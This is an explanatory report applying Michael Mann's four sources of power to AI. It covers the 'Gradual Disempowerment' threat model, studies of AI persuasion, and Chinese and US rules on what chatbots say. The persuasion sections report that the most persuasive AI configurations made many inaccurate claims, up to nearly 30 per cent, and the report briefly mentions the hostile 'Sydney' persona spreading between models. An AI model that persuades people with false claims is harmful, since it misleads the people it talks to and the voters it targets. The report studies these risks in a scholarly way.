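# AI and Michael Mann's four sources of social power: ideological, economic, military and political

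## Mann's four sources of power and what AI could change about them

The sociologist Michael Mann identifies ideological, economic, military and political power as the four sources of social power. His scheme, usually called the IEMP model after their initials, is a tool in historical sociology for explaining how some people get others to act, and why rulers, employers, churches and armies gain or lose power relative to one another. Mann, born in 1942 and long a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, presented it in the first volume of *The sources of social power* (Mann, 1986), a four-volume history that runs from prehistory to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis.

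Artificial intelligence (AI) matters to Mann's scheme because nobody has ever held much power alone. A general needs soldiers, a factory owner needs workers and a government needs clerks, and they can all work slowly, bargain or quit. If AI systems can do their work, this check on power may weaken. Mann built his model on empires, churches and factories, so the application to AI is this report's, not his.

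### Overlapping networks

As a young lecturer, Mann compared Max Weber's three-part scheme of class, status and party with the three levels that Marxists of the time used, which were economic, ideological and political. Many of his friends explained the nuclear arms race as a by-product of the struggle between capitalism and communism, but to Mann it looked more like the great-power rivalries of earlier centuries. He concluded that the model needed a fourth source, military power, separate from political power.

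Mann also objects to the word "society" because he denies that French society, for example, is a single thing with a clear boundary. A person in France belongs to several networks, including a state that stops at the border, markets that cross it, and perhaps a church led from Rome. The boundaries of these networks have rarely coincided, so new organisations can grow in the gaps between old ones. Mann attributes much social change to that process. Domhoff, in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*, a guide to the model for students of American politics, gives the example of merchants in medieval Europe, who gained their independence among small, weak states that could not easily seize their property.

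Mann asked whether one of the four sources is ultimately decisive, as Friedrich Engels had said of the economy, and his answer is "probably" no. Sometimes one source proves decisive, but more often a combination does. He calls his scheme a model rather than a theory, meaning that researchers should check all four sources before explaining anything large-scale.

As Domhoff stresses, Mann picks out these four sources because they are the most effective means of organising people, whatever those people want. The list therefore does not rest on a view of human nature.

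### The four sources

Ideological power comes from organising meaning, norms and ritual. The Catholic Church was its main holder in medieval Europe. Domhoff describes how the Church won loyalty and money by answering questions about death, guilt and the purpose of life, and how its shared norms kept enough peace for trade and private property to develop. Mann credits this more to ritual than to doctrine. He distinguishes ideologies that cross the boundaries of states and classes, as Christianity did, from morale that strengthens an existing group. Schroeder's *Introduction* to a 2006 collection of essays on Mann gives the street-level organisations of fascist paramilitaries as an example of such morale.

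Economic power comes from organising the extraction, production, distribution and consumption of goods. Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, uses General Motors to show how economic power differs from a government's power. The company controlled the assembly of cars and some of the life chances of its employees, shareholders and customers, but it did not rule the land around Detroit. Economic power also produces classes. Open conflict between them has been rarer than one might expect, because people without property have usually found it very hard to organise over a wide area.

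Mann changed his definition of military power. He first defined it as physical force in the form of concentrated coercion, but decided that "coercion" was too broad, because an employer who threatens dismissal and a bishop who intimidates a priest into silence both coerce without commanding troops. He later defined it as "the social organization of concentrated lethal violence". He treats military power as separate from the state because others can hold it too, including guerrillas, criminal gangs and the British East India Company, a trading firm with its own army. Officers can also use it to overthrow the government they serve.

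In Mann's usage, only states have political power, which comes from the centralised regulation of a territory through laws, courts, councils and ministries. A state can be quite small. Domhoff quotes Mann on a monarchy of 1505 that ran a household, paid a few counsellors, dispensed justice, regulated foreign trade, issued coins and fought an occasional war, all on almost certainly less than one per cent of national wealth.

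The sources also differ in pace. Economic power affects daily life slowly and constantly. Ideological movements arise suddenly and unpredictably. Military power acts in violent bursts, though its techniques develop over generations. Political power is based in institutions with fixed borders.

### Organisational reach

Mann also sorts power by how it works on people. *Types of power*, a set of university lecture notes on his work, summarises the definitions. Authoritative power works through commands and conscious obedience, while diffused power spreads through a population without anyone giving orders. Intensive power organises people tightly and gets a great deal out of them, while extensive power organises large numbers of people over long distances but gets only limited cooperation. These two distinctions give four combinations. Mann's accounts of armies and markets provide examples of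 three, and a general strike is an example of the fourth.

| | Intensive | Extensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Authoritative** | An army's control of daily life in the district around its garrison | Tribute that distant peoples hand over to avoid a punitive expedition |
| **Diffused** | A general strike that spreads from workplace to workplace | Trade in a market that crosses many borders |

According to Mann, an army controls less of people's behaviour the farther away they are. Directing everyday behaviour by force takes so many troops and supplies that it works only close to the army and its lines of communication. Much farther out, an army can still punish open defiance, and people comply in broad terms to avoid this. Britain's expedition to the Falkland Islands could defeat the Argentine regime, and could have repeated the punishment, but Mann thought it incapable of giving the islands a political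 future.

The four sources rely on command and diffusion to different degrees. Ideologies mostly spread by diffusion, though churches also give commands. Economies combine diffused power in markets with authoritative power inside large corporations. Armies and states work by command.

Mann also distinguishes distributive power, which some people hold over others, from collective power, which people gain jointly over nature or outsiders. He took this distinction from the sociologist Talcott Parsons. A technology can greatly increase collective power while leaving the distribution of power much as it was. On Schroeder's reading of Mann, this happened in the industrial revolution, when capitalism and industry transformed what states and economies could do without fundamentally transforming the relations between classes. So evidence that AI makes an organisation more productive does not by itself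 show that AI changes who holds power inside it.

### Despotic and infrastructural power

Mann's best-known distinction is between two kinds of state power. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into everyday life and carry out decisions across its whole territory. Mann illustrates despotic power with the Red Queen, who shouts "off with his head" and is obeyed if the person is at hand. A Chinese emperor had that kind of power over anyone in his domain, but had difficulty reaching people who were out of sight. Elected leaders today do not dare to kill their opponents, but their tax offices can assess everyone's income at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

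A state may have much or little of either, which gives four types.

| | Low infrastructural power | High infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Low despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | Bureaucratic: today's capitalist democracies |
| **High despotic power** | Imperial: Egypt, Assyria, Persia, Rome | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union |

A feudal king governed through lords, clerics and towns, who supplied and controlled the means of governing. An imperial ruler had his own agents, but they had little influence over local life without the help of other powerful groups. In a bureaucratic state (Schroeder uses the later label "bureaucratic-democratic"), groups outside the government direct it, and its officials enforce the resulting decisions everywhere. In an authoritarian state, all significant power has to go through the state's chain of command, which rivals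 cannot escape.

These are pure types, and Mann doubts that real dictatorships combine full despotic power with full reach. He thinks Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union probably gave up some reach for their despotism, since neither mobilised its people in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. If he is right, despotism has lost rulers some cooperation, and part of the worry about AI is that it could reduce this disadvantage.

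Over the long run infrastructural power has grown, while despotic power has gone up and down with no overall trend. Mann attributes the growth to the division of labour within the state and to techniques of control such as literacy, coinage, standard weights, faster transport and the telegraph. None of these techniques inherently belongs to states, and Mann uses writing as an example. In Mesopotamia, writing began in the storehouses of city temples, where scribes recorded property and debts. For a long time it stayed inside the bureaucracy and helped sustain the first empires. Then the script became simpler, and by around 1000 BC traders, village priests and small seafaring peoples such as the Phoenicians were using alphabets. Their power came to rival that of the despotic empires. Techniques have also spread from firms to states. The Soviet state, for example, used methods of accounting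 and surveillance much like those that capitalist firms had pioneered. Whoever first gains from a technique of control may therefore not keep the advantage, although in the case of writing the change took many centuries.

### Power needs an organisation to carry it

Schroeder says that an idea "can't do anything" if it is not in a network or an organisation, and this rule applies throughout. Mann applies it to the French Revolution. He accepts that its ideas mattered a great deal at the time, but thinks they had limited effect beyond France because the networks that carried them did not stretch very far and France lost the war in 1815. In his *Introduction* to a second collection on Mann, Schroeder says this refusal to credit ideology without a network is useful because it discourages reading large changes into short-lived shifts of opinion. However, he thinks Mann is wrong to deny that science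 and technology are a separate source of power.

The same rule applies to material resources. Iron added to military power when foundries cast cannon and armies learned to use them. By extension, a trained AI model, or a warehouse of the chips that run it, gives nobody power over anyone until a company, ministry, army or movement uses it. So in each case one has to find the organisation and ask what AI has changed inside it.

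### The argument from dependence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence step by step, even without a machine revolt, through ordinary decisions to use AI where it is cheaper or better.

"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with three large systems: the economy, culture and states. It argues that all three serve human wants tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without human labour and thought, so those in charge have to keep people alive, able and reasonably willing. The paper considers this second restraint more important, and easier to overlook because nobody has seen a world without it. If AI takes over the work, that restraint disappears and deliberate steering weakens as well.

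Most people's economic power depends on their wages. Around 60 per cent of United States output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI did that work, wages would disappear and strikes would lose their force. People might still live well on investments or state payments, but they would have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the worst case, they could no longer afford land, energy or food.

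The argument about culture borrows from evolutionary theory. Beliefs and customs have needed people to carry them, so a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to die out with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on cultural material, which could remove that limit. An early example in the paper is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts ended up in training data, and other companies' models later adopted the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The example is weak because human users did the sharing, out of amusement or alarm. The paper partly concedes the weakness by calling the actual harm small.

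The historical evidence is strongest for states. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and the authors follow the historian Charles Tilly in treating that need as a main reason why states extended schooling and political rights. Governments that need their citizens less, such as those funded by oil revenue, tend to be less accountable to them. Even a totalitarian regime has to staff its security services with people, who can refuse orders and may stage a coup if the government mistreats their families. Officials in courts and government offices also restrain the state, because they apply the law with some discretion. An automated state could do without much of this cooperation, and the authors expect competition between states to push governments towards automation.

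Oil states provide only partial evidence for this argument. They show that a government can grow more independent of its citizens once it no longer needs their taxes, but not what happens when it no longer needs its soldiers and clerks, because oil states still employ both. A government's dependence on its citizens has also never guaranteed that it would treat them decently. The authors acknowledge that systems reliant on people have produced atrocities. They claim only that this reliance limited how bad conditions could get, since a system that failed to support basic human needs eventually collapsed.

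The main question is whether AI will replace people across the board. One objection is that when earlier machines took over narrow tasks, workers moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a system able to do nearly all mental work leaves few tasks to move on to. This reply is sound, but it makes the whole argument depend on AI of that kind. Another objection is that people could protect themselves through politics, for instance by taxing AI profits and sharing out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues answer that citizens who live on state payments have lost their economic hold over the state, while the state has gained one over them. That seems right about bargaining power, but it may not settle the matter, because courts, elections and property rights might last long after the need that helped to produce them has gone.

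Mann's four sources of power don't map exactly onto the three systems that Kulveit and colleagues discuss. Culture corresponds roughly to ideological power, and the economy and the state correspond to economic and political power. Military power has no separate counterpart because they put the military inside the state, in a "security apparatus" with the police and the intelligence services. That may do little harm for their purpose, but their point about coups depends on soldiers being able to act against the government, which is one of Mann's reasons for keeping military and political power apart. A government that automates its paperwork still has to worry that its army could turn against it, and autonomous weapons may give the army less reason to fear the government.

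The two accounts also differ in whose power they discuss. *Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly about humanity as a whole losing influence to systems that no longer depend on people, though it recognises that a small group might gain from the change. Mann writes about particular groups and what they can make others do, and he expects each source of power to develop by its own logic and to affect the others in unpredictable ways. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one system to spread to the rest, and only actual cases can show which expectation is closer to the truth.

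### Three questions for every case

The argument from dependence becomes easier to test when one asks the same things of each use of AI:

1. Whose cooperation did the power-holder need before?
2. Who is still needed?
3. Can those people refuse?

These questions and the two terms used here to sort the answers are this reference's, not Mann's. *Substitution* means AI does the work of people whose cooperation a power-holder used to need. *Amplification* means AI extends the reach of people the power-holder still needs. The difference matters because amplification can give those people more leverage, if a few of them now do what once took hundreds.

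The question about refusal needs the most care. A legal right to refuse gives little power to someone who can be readily replaced or who faces prison for using it. The number of people who refuse also matters, since a project that can survive one resignation may not survive the loss of a whole department.

The gun in colonial conquest is a good test case because historians who dispute much else in Mann's account of Europe's rise agree with him about Europe's military advantage. European states had learned to concentrate firepower through centuries of war with one another, first with cannon on warships and later with artillery batteries and infantry armed with handguns. Their armies could then defeat Asian armies many times their size.

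Before the gun, a conqueror who faced a large army needed an army of roughly similar size, whose men were willing to keep marching and fighting. To hold what he had won, he also needed local people to govern for him. Firepower greatly reduced the number of soldiers he needed, but he still needed men to sail the ships and fire the guns, and each of them mattered more than a soldier had before. In the terms above, the gun substituted for the soldiers he no longer needed and amplified those he still did.

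Better weapons helped empires conquer territory but did much less to reduce their need for local rulers and officials, who could refuse to cooperate. In Adereth's *An interview with Michael Mann*, Mann says that the age of empires has ended because conquerors can no longer find native clients to help them rule, or find them only in countries already divided by civil war. The United States had far better weapons than any colonial army, yet Mann points out that although it could destroy Saddam Hussein, it could not impose a client government on Iraq.

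## Ideological power: AI persuaders against human campaigners

An ideology needs people to spread it. Churches have relied on preachers, parties on canvassers and movements on activists, and many of these people worked for little or nothing because they believed in the cause. Their belief gave them some power over their leaders, since disappointed believers can stop helping or start a rival church. Conversational AI models can now do some of this work, and several research teams have measured how well they do it.

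### The contest with debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The researchers recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had each one chat by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, without saying which. In all, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic, which let the researchers separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of taking part.

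Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten UK policy questions. Participants rated a position on scales of 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with that in the control group. In the first experiment, the human persuaders were ordinary members of the public, winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and 56 world championship debaters. The debaters chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised on real participants for about an hour and a half, and competed for bonuses of £1,000. Across the first two experiments, AI moved opinion by 13.9 points, about 6 points more than the debaters did, and no individual human outperformed it.

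The second experiment tested why the AI had won. The researchers gave 43 debaters a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at key moments. They also made some of the AI models write at roughly a debater's length and speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Wait before a reply | Points behind full-speed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
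| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| Slowed AI | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Full-speed AI | 294 | under 1 second | – |

When slowed to human speed, AI only tied with the coached debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues think AI's advantage comes from the amount of information it delivers. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Among the human persuaders too, those who made more claims tended to change more minds. AI therefore seems to persuade in the same way as good human persuaders, but it makes many more claims in the same few minutes. The gap might shrink in spoken conversation, where both sides would have to keep to the pace of talking, but these experiments did not test speech.

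The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a UK firm, because canvassing is closer than debating to the work parties and charities need. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. They moved opinion by 6.9 points, and AI moved it by 5.9 points more than they did.

In the fourth experiment the researchers measured donations instead of opinions. They gave each participant a £1 bonus, any part of which could be donated to Save the Children after the conversation. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. AI persuaded more people to donate, and the donors gave larger amounts.

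Some of that gap may come from the set-up. The researchers told the model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to give concrete facts about what a single donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in earlier research. The canvassers had to type, without the voice, face and manner that may help them elsewhere, and they could not paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also easier than setting up a monthly payment. Even so, the money and the charity were real, and the canvassers were raising funds for a cause that their firm knew well.

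### Persuasive models and false claims

An earlier, larger study had produced a similar finding about information. In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* each published experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. In the *Science* paper, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues, then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

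Tailoring messages to each listener, which many people had feared would make AI persuasive, added less than half a point on average. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, equal in size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. Models that the researchers told to use facts and evidence were 27 per cent more persuasive than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to the listener's moral values did worse than those told simply to be persuasive.

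The more persuasive version of GPT-4o made accurate claims only 62 per cent of the time when it was told to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by about 16 points, with nearly 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. Making things up does not seem to explain the persuasion, because a model told to do so was no more persuasive than one that was not. A model that produces many claims quickly probably gets more of them wrong.

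The *Nature* experiments tested loyalty to candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on both papers, describes how Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100, much less than in the *Science* results but more than political advertising usually achieves. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits. Voters had presumably thought much more about Trump than about psychedelics. If that explains the difference, AI will have the most trouble changing the firm commitments that matter most to a church or a party. In every country tested, models that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning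 ones, although the researchers had instructed them all to stick to facts.

Most of the effect of a conversation fades within months. In the *Science* experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month, and in the *Nature* experiments about a third did. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in their contest with debaters and canvassers again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor AI had any detectable effect on what they gave.

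### From opinions to actions

A movement also needs people to act, and persuading them to act is a separate task from persuading them to agree. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which reports experiments with 14,779 UK adults. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

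The versions of AI that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures, and the researchers found no correlation between the two. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Helping people plan when and how they would act got more of them to sign, and a model free to mix all the strategies got the most.

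The two effects also appeared in different people. Opinions shifted mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already did. Someone building a movement wants converts who then act, so AI with these effects is more useful to an organisation that already has sympathisers.

Signing a petition takes a minute or two. The only test of sustained effort in these experiments, and the closest they came to measuring commitment, was a dull task in which participants could click the screen up to 100 times to raise more money for the organisation. Those who had talked to AI clicked only about two more times than the control group, and the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one petition, on child poverty.

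### Whether real audiences stay

The people in these experiments were paid to take part, but a voter at home can delete the message, and most do. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that a voter has to receive a message before accepting it, and that most research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance. In their survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots using models from early 2025 were about as persuasive as a human speaker on video or a real campaign advertisement. The researchers then tried to attract a real audience.

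About $200 of advertisements on Meta's platforms invited people to talk to a chatbot and led to 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. The next attempt offered $1 to anyone who took part. Of the 8,253 people who saw that offer, 73 wrote at least two messages, which is less than 1%.

Chen and colleagues estimate from these figures that a chatbot costs between $48 and $74 for each voter it persuades, against $100 for video advertising. The comparison depends heavily on how much of the effect measured in a survey would survive in real life. They assumed that all of the chatbot's effect would survive, but only 1 per cent of an advertisement's, which was the lowest answer from the twelve experts they asked. The median answer was 14 per cent, which would reduce the cost of advertising to about $7 per persuaded voter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions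 may favour the chatbot, and they found that people who came through Meta behaved differently in conversation from the paid participants. Their finding that audiences are hard to attract is better supported than their finding that chatbots are cheap.

Campaigns have since tried it on a larger scale. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, the Democratic-aligned group Defend Our Courts hired a company, Convos, to send AI text messages supporting the candidate Chris Taylor. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that the messages went to more than a million voters and led to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, the AI introduced itself as a virtual assistant, and the group targeted voters it had identified as undecided. WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text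 messages using AI* reports that another firm, Vector Political, said it had sent two and a half million texts this year and had between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations. The firm said that 5 to 10 per cent of people reply, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those exchange ten or more messages.

In all three cases, roughly one person in a hundred had a conversation, so the objection is right about most people. The experiments still matter, because some people do choose to talk to a political chatbot, a few of them at length, and texts cost so little that a campaign can keep sending them even if most are ignored. If each of the 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin had the lasting effect of about five percentage points that Chen and colleagues measured in their survey, together they would have produced about 500 votes. Taylor won by a large margin, so the conversations are unlikely to have decided the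 result, and without a control group nobody can say whether they changed any votes. The University of Virginia's *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on WhatsApp during Brazil's October 2026 elections that should give better evidence, though its aim is to reduce belief in conspiracy theories, not to win votes.

Knowing that the persuader is a machine does not seem to put people off much. Participants in the *Nature* experiments knew that AI would try to persuade them, but it still shifted their views (Nature Asia, 2025). Chen and colleagues' chatbot did equally well whether it claimed to be human or disclosed that it was AI. A reputation for taking sides may be more damaging, and a party's chatbot can hardly avoid looking partisan. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* bases its finding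 on an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics.

### What believers supply besides arguments

The debaters and canvassers whom AI outperformed were professionals arguing for a prize or a wage, rather than believers in a cause. The results still suggest that persuaders don't have to be sincere or warm. In 71 per cent of the human conversations on policy, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Participants in the donation experiment also rated AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

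Preachers and activists, however, do much of their work among people who know them. The participants in the debating and canvassing experiments were talking to strangers, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI may not have the same advantage over someone the audience already trusts. An activist who has gone to prison for a cause, or a priest who has conducted half the village's funerals, has shown a commitment that AI cannot match by supplying facts faster.

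Mann credits the medieval Church's ritual more than its doctrine, which raises a different difficulty. People who recite a creed together already know it, but each of them sees the others take part, and they all come back the following week. By contrast, if a chatbot persuades 10,000 people in separate conversations, none of them knows about the others or has any particular reason to think that anyone else would join a march.

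Repetition is easier for AI to supply. Most of AI's effect had gone after ten months, but participants had generally had only one conversation on each issue. Churches rely on repeated sermons, and a chatbot could likewise talk to someone every day at little cost. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and grow attached to them. Religious chatbots and AI companions would test this better than paid conversations, because people can choose to return to them for months. Even then, users' attachment to a chatbot would not be enough to bind them to one another.

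None of the experiments tested morale, the other form of ideological power in Mann's account. The researchers asked people for an opinion, a signature or part of a pound. In Mann's terms this is extensive power, which is very different from the intensive kind that makes people take risks.

AI may still help an organisation that already has morale by finding it recruits. The petition experiments worked best on existing sympathisers, and everyone who signed gave the organisation an email address. Its members can then invite the signers to a meeting, introduce them to each other and turn them into a group.

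### Who a campaign still needs

Before AI, a party that wanted to hold thousands of conversations needed thousands of volunteers or the money to hire canvassers. AI can now replace most of these people in typed conversations with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that companies, campaigns and governments could use it to replace the professional persuaders they employ for such work. The head of Convos, quoted by WNYC, sells his product as "the greatest volunteer you've ever had".

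Volunteers campaign for candidates they agree with, so an unpopular candidate has trouble finding them. A candidate with money can use AI to make up for the shortage. AI may also help a small charity that has a popular cause and hardly any staff, so it does not always favour the powerful. But it makes the number of conversations leaders can have about a cause depend less on how many people believe in it.

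The leaders still need donors, staff who choose the targets and write the instructions, and networks that will carry the messages. If they want crowds, local branches or people who will take risks, they also need members. AI amplifies the work of those members and the staff who organise them by letting them reach far more people. Members, staff and the audience can all refuse to go along, much as they could before.

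A volunteer who discovers that a script is false may refuse to read it out, but volunteers lose most of their power to refuse when AI replaces them. Audiences seem unlikely to provide this check instead. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false.

A campaign that depends on AI also depends on the company that builds the model. That company can refuse to let the model argue for certain positions, a power that may come to matter more than any canvasser's. But Hackenburg and colleagues found in the *Science* experiments that a campaign might manage without the leading companies. They took a small, freely available version of Meta's Llama and added a second model that chose the most persuasive of at least a dozen draft replies at each turn. This made the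 small model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They trained the second model on more than 56,000 recorded conversations. A national party could collect that many, though a small organization such as a village church would not have them.

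## Ideological power: who decides what chatbots say

A chatbot's developer influences how it answers questions about politics, history and religion, so all its users talk to a model with much the same outlook. The company decides that outlook where no government intervenes, but governments have begun to give developers instructions about it. China requires chatbots that serve its public to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. The United States has no comparable law, but in July 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and politically neutral.

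Developers can shape a model's answers at four points. They choose the text it learns from. In post-training, they fine-tune it on examples of good and bad answers. They can write a system prompt, standing instructions that accompany every conversation and that users usually don't see. Finally, they can add filters, separate programs that block certain questions or answers. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive, but its effects stay in the model wherever it is used. Developers can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but it affects only the conversations that include it.

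### China's examination for chatbots

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires services to uphold the core socialist values. It also bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, and exempt research and other uses closed to the public. A company whose chatbot could sway public opinion must assess the chatbot's safety and register its algorithm with the authorities. If the chatbot produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model through further training and report the matter.

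These duties are vague, but a technical standard issued in February 2024 by the national committee TC260 quantified them. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks, eight of them under the heading of violating the core socialist values. These eight include subversion, separatism and harm to the state's image, but also terrorism, pornography and false information, so the heading covers both political censorship and content rules like those in many countries. Companies have to prepare banks of test questions, draw random samples from them and check the model's answers.

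| Type of question | Size of the bank | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 or more | 1,000 or more, for each of three checking methods | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 or more | 300 or more | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 or more | 300 or more | No more than 5% refused |

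The three checking methods are human review, keyword searches and classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into categories.

The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so a chatbot that avoided every question about China would fail. The company has to train it to discuss these subjects acceptably, which is harder than blocking a list of words.

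The 90 per cent mark is less strict about politics than it looks. The standard recommends at least 50 questions for each of the eight risks under core socialist values, and only three of those risks (subversion, separatism, and harm to national security or the state's image) are directly political. A company that prepared the minimum would have 150 such questions in a bank of 2,000. Its model could get all of them wrong and still score about 92 per cent if its other answers were perfect. The model would probably fail the refusal test, however, because the same three risks make up at least 60 of the 500 questions in that test, or 12 per cent, and a model may answer no more than 5 per cent.

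Controls on training data come earlier in the process. Companies must sample each source before collecting from it and again afterwards, and reject it if more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". They may not train on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. Human labellers then mark examples for fine-tuning, and a reviewer must approve every safety label. Once the service is running, companies use keyword lists and classifiers to screen what users type. The recommended list has at least 10,000 keywords and is updated weekly. A user who enters forbidden material three times in a row, or five times in a day, can lose access.

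The companies are responsible for most of this work. They can run the assessment themselves or hire someone to do it, and at least three people in positions of responsibility must sign the report. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud, all of which sell AI services, helped to draft the standard. DeepSeek also helped to draft its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025. The newer standard keeps the 90 per cent requirement in its main text but moves the question banks to an appendix of reference methods. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that translated both documents, thinks it is unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced when Chinese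 companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

In its introduction to *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a draft standard on training data, CSET notes that the Chinese definition of safety covers criticism of Communist Party rule as well as physical harm and disinformation.

### Rules for artificial companions

Since 15 July 2026, China has had separate rules for chatbots that act as friends, partners or relatives. Five government departments issued them, according to *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (Chen, 2026). The rules cover services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional contact, according to the law firm summary *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). They don't cover customer service, question answering, work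 assistants or education, but the 2023 measures still apply to those services.

Companions may not carry out illegal religious activities or promote "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that undermine the Party's own. Their training data must comply with the core socialist values. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, which discussed an earlier draft, called turning that kind of requirement into concrete steps a major challenge. Companies must file a safety assessment before launch and another when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Fines are at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when someone comes to harm. That seems too little to worry a large company, though an order to close the service would matter much more.

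Many of the rules protect users from the companies. Minors may not have virtual partners or virtual family members, and chatbots must display a reminder of the time after every two hours of continuous use. By limiting emotional dependence, these protections also limit the ideological power that any company could gain over its users through daily conversation. The ban on illegal religious activity should also make it harder for an unapproved church to reach people through a companion chatbot.

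### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The American approach works through contracts. Executive Order 14319, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, science and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means it does not slant answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for or can readily see those judgments.

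DEI is the only dogma that the order names, which makes it a strange definition of neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget removed those words when it repeated the principle in its guidance to agencies that December. The guidance, by its director Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, also shows how little the government planned to test for itself. Agencies must ask for four things:

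- the developer's policy on acceptable use
- a technical description of the model
- instructions for users
- a way to report answers that break the principles

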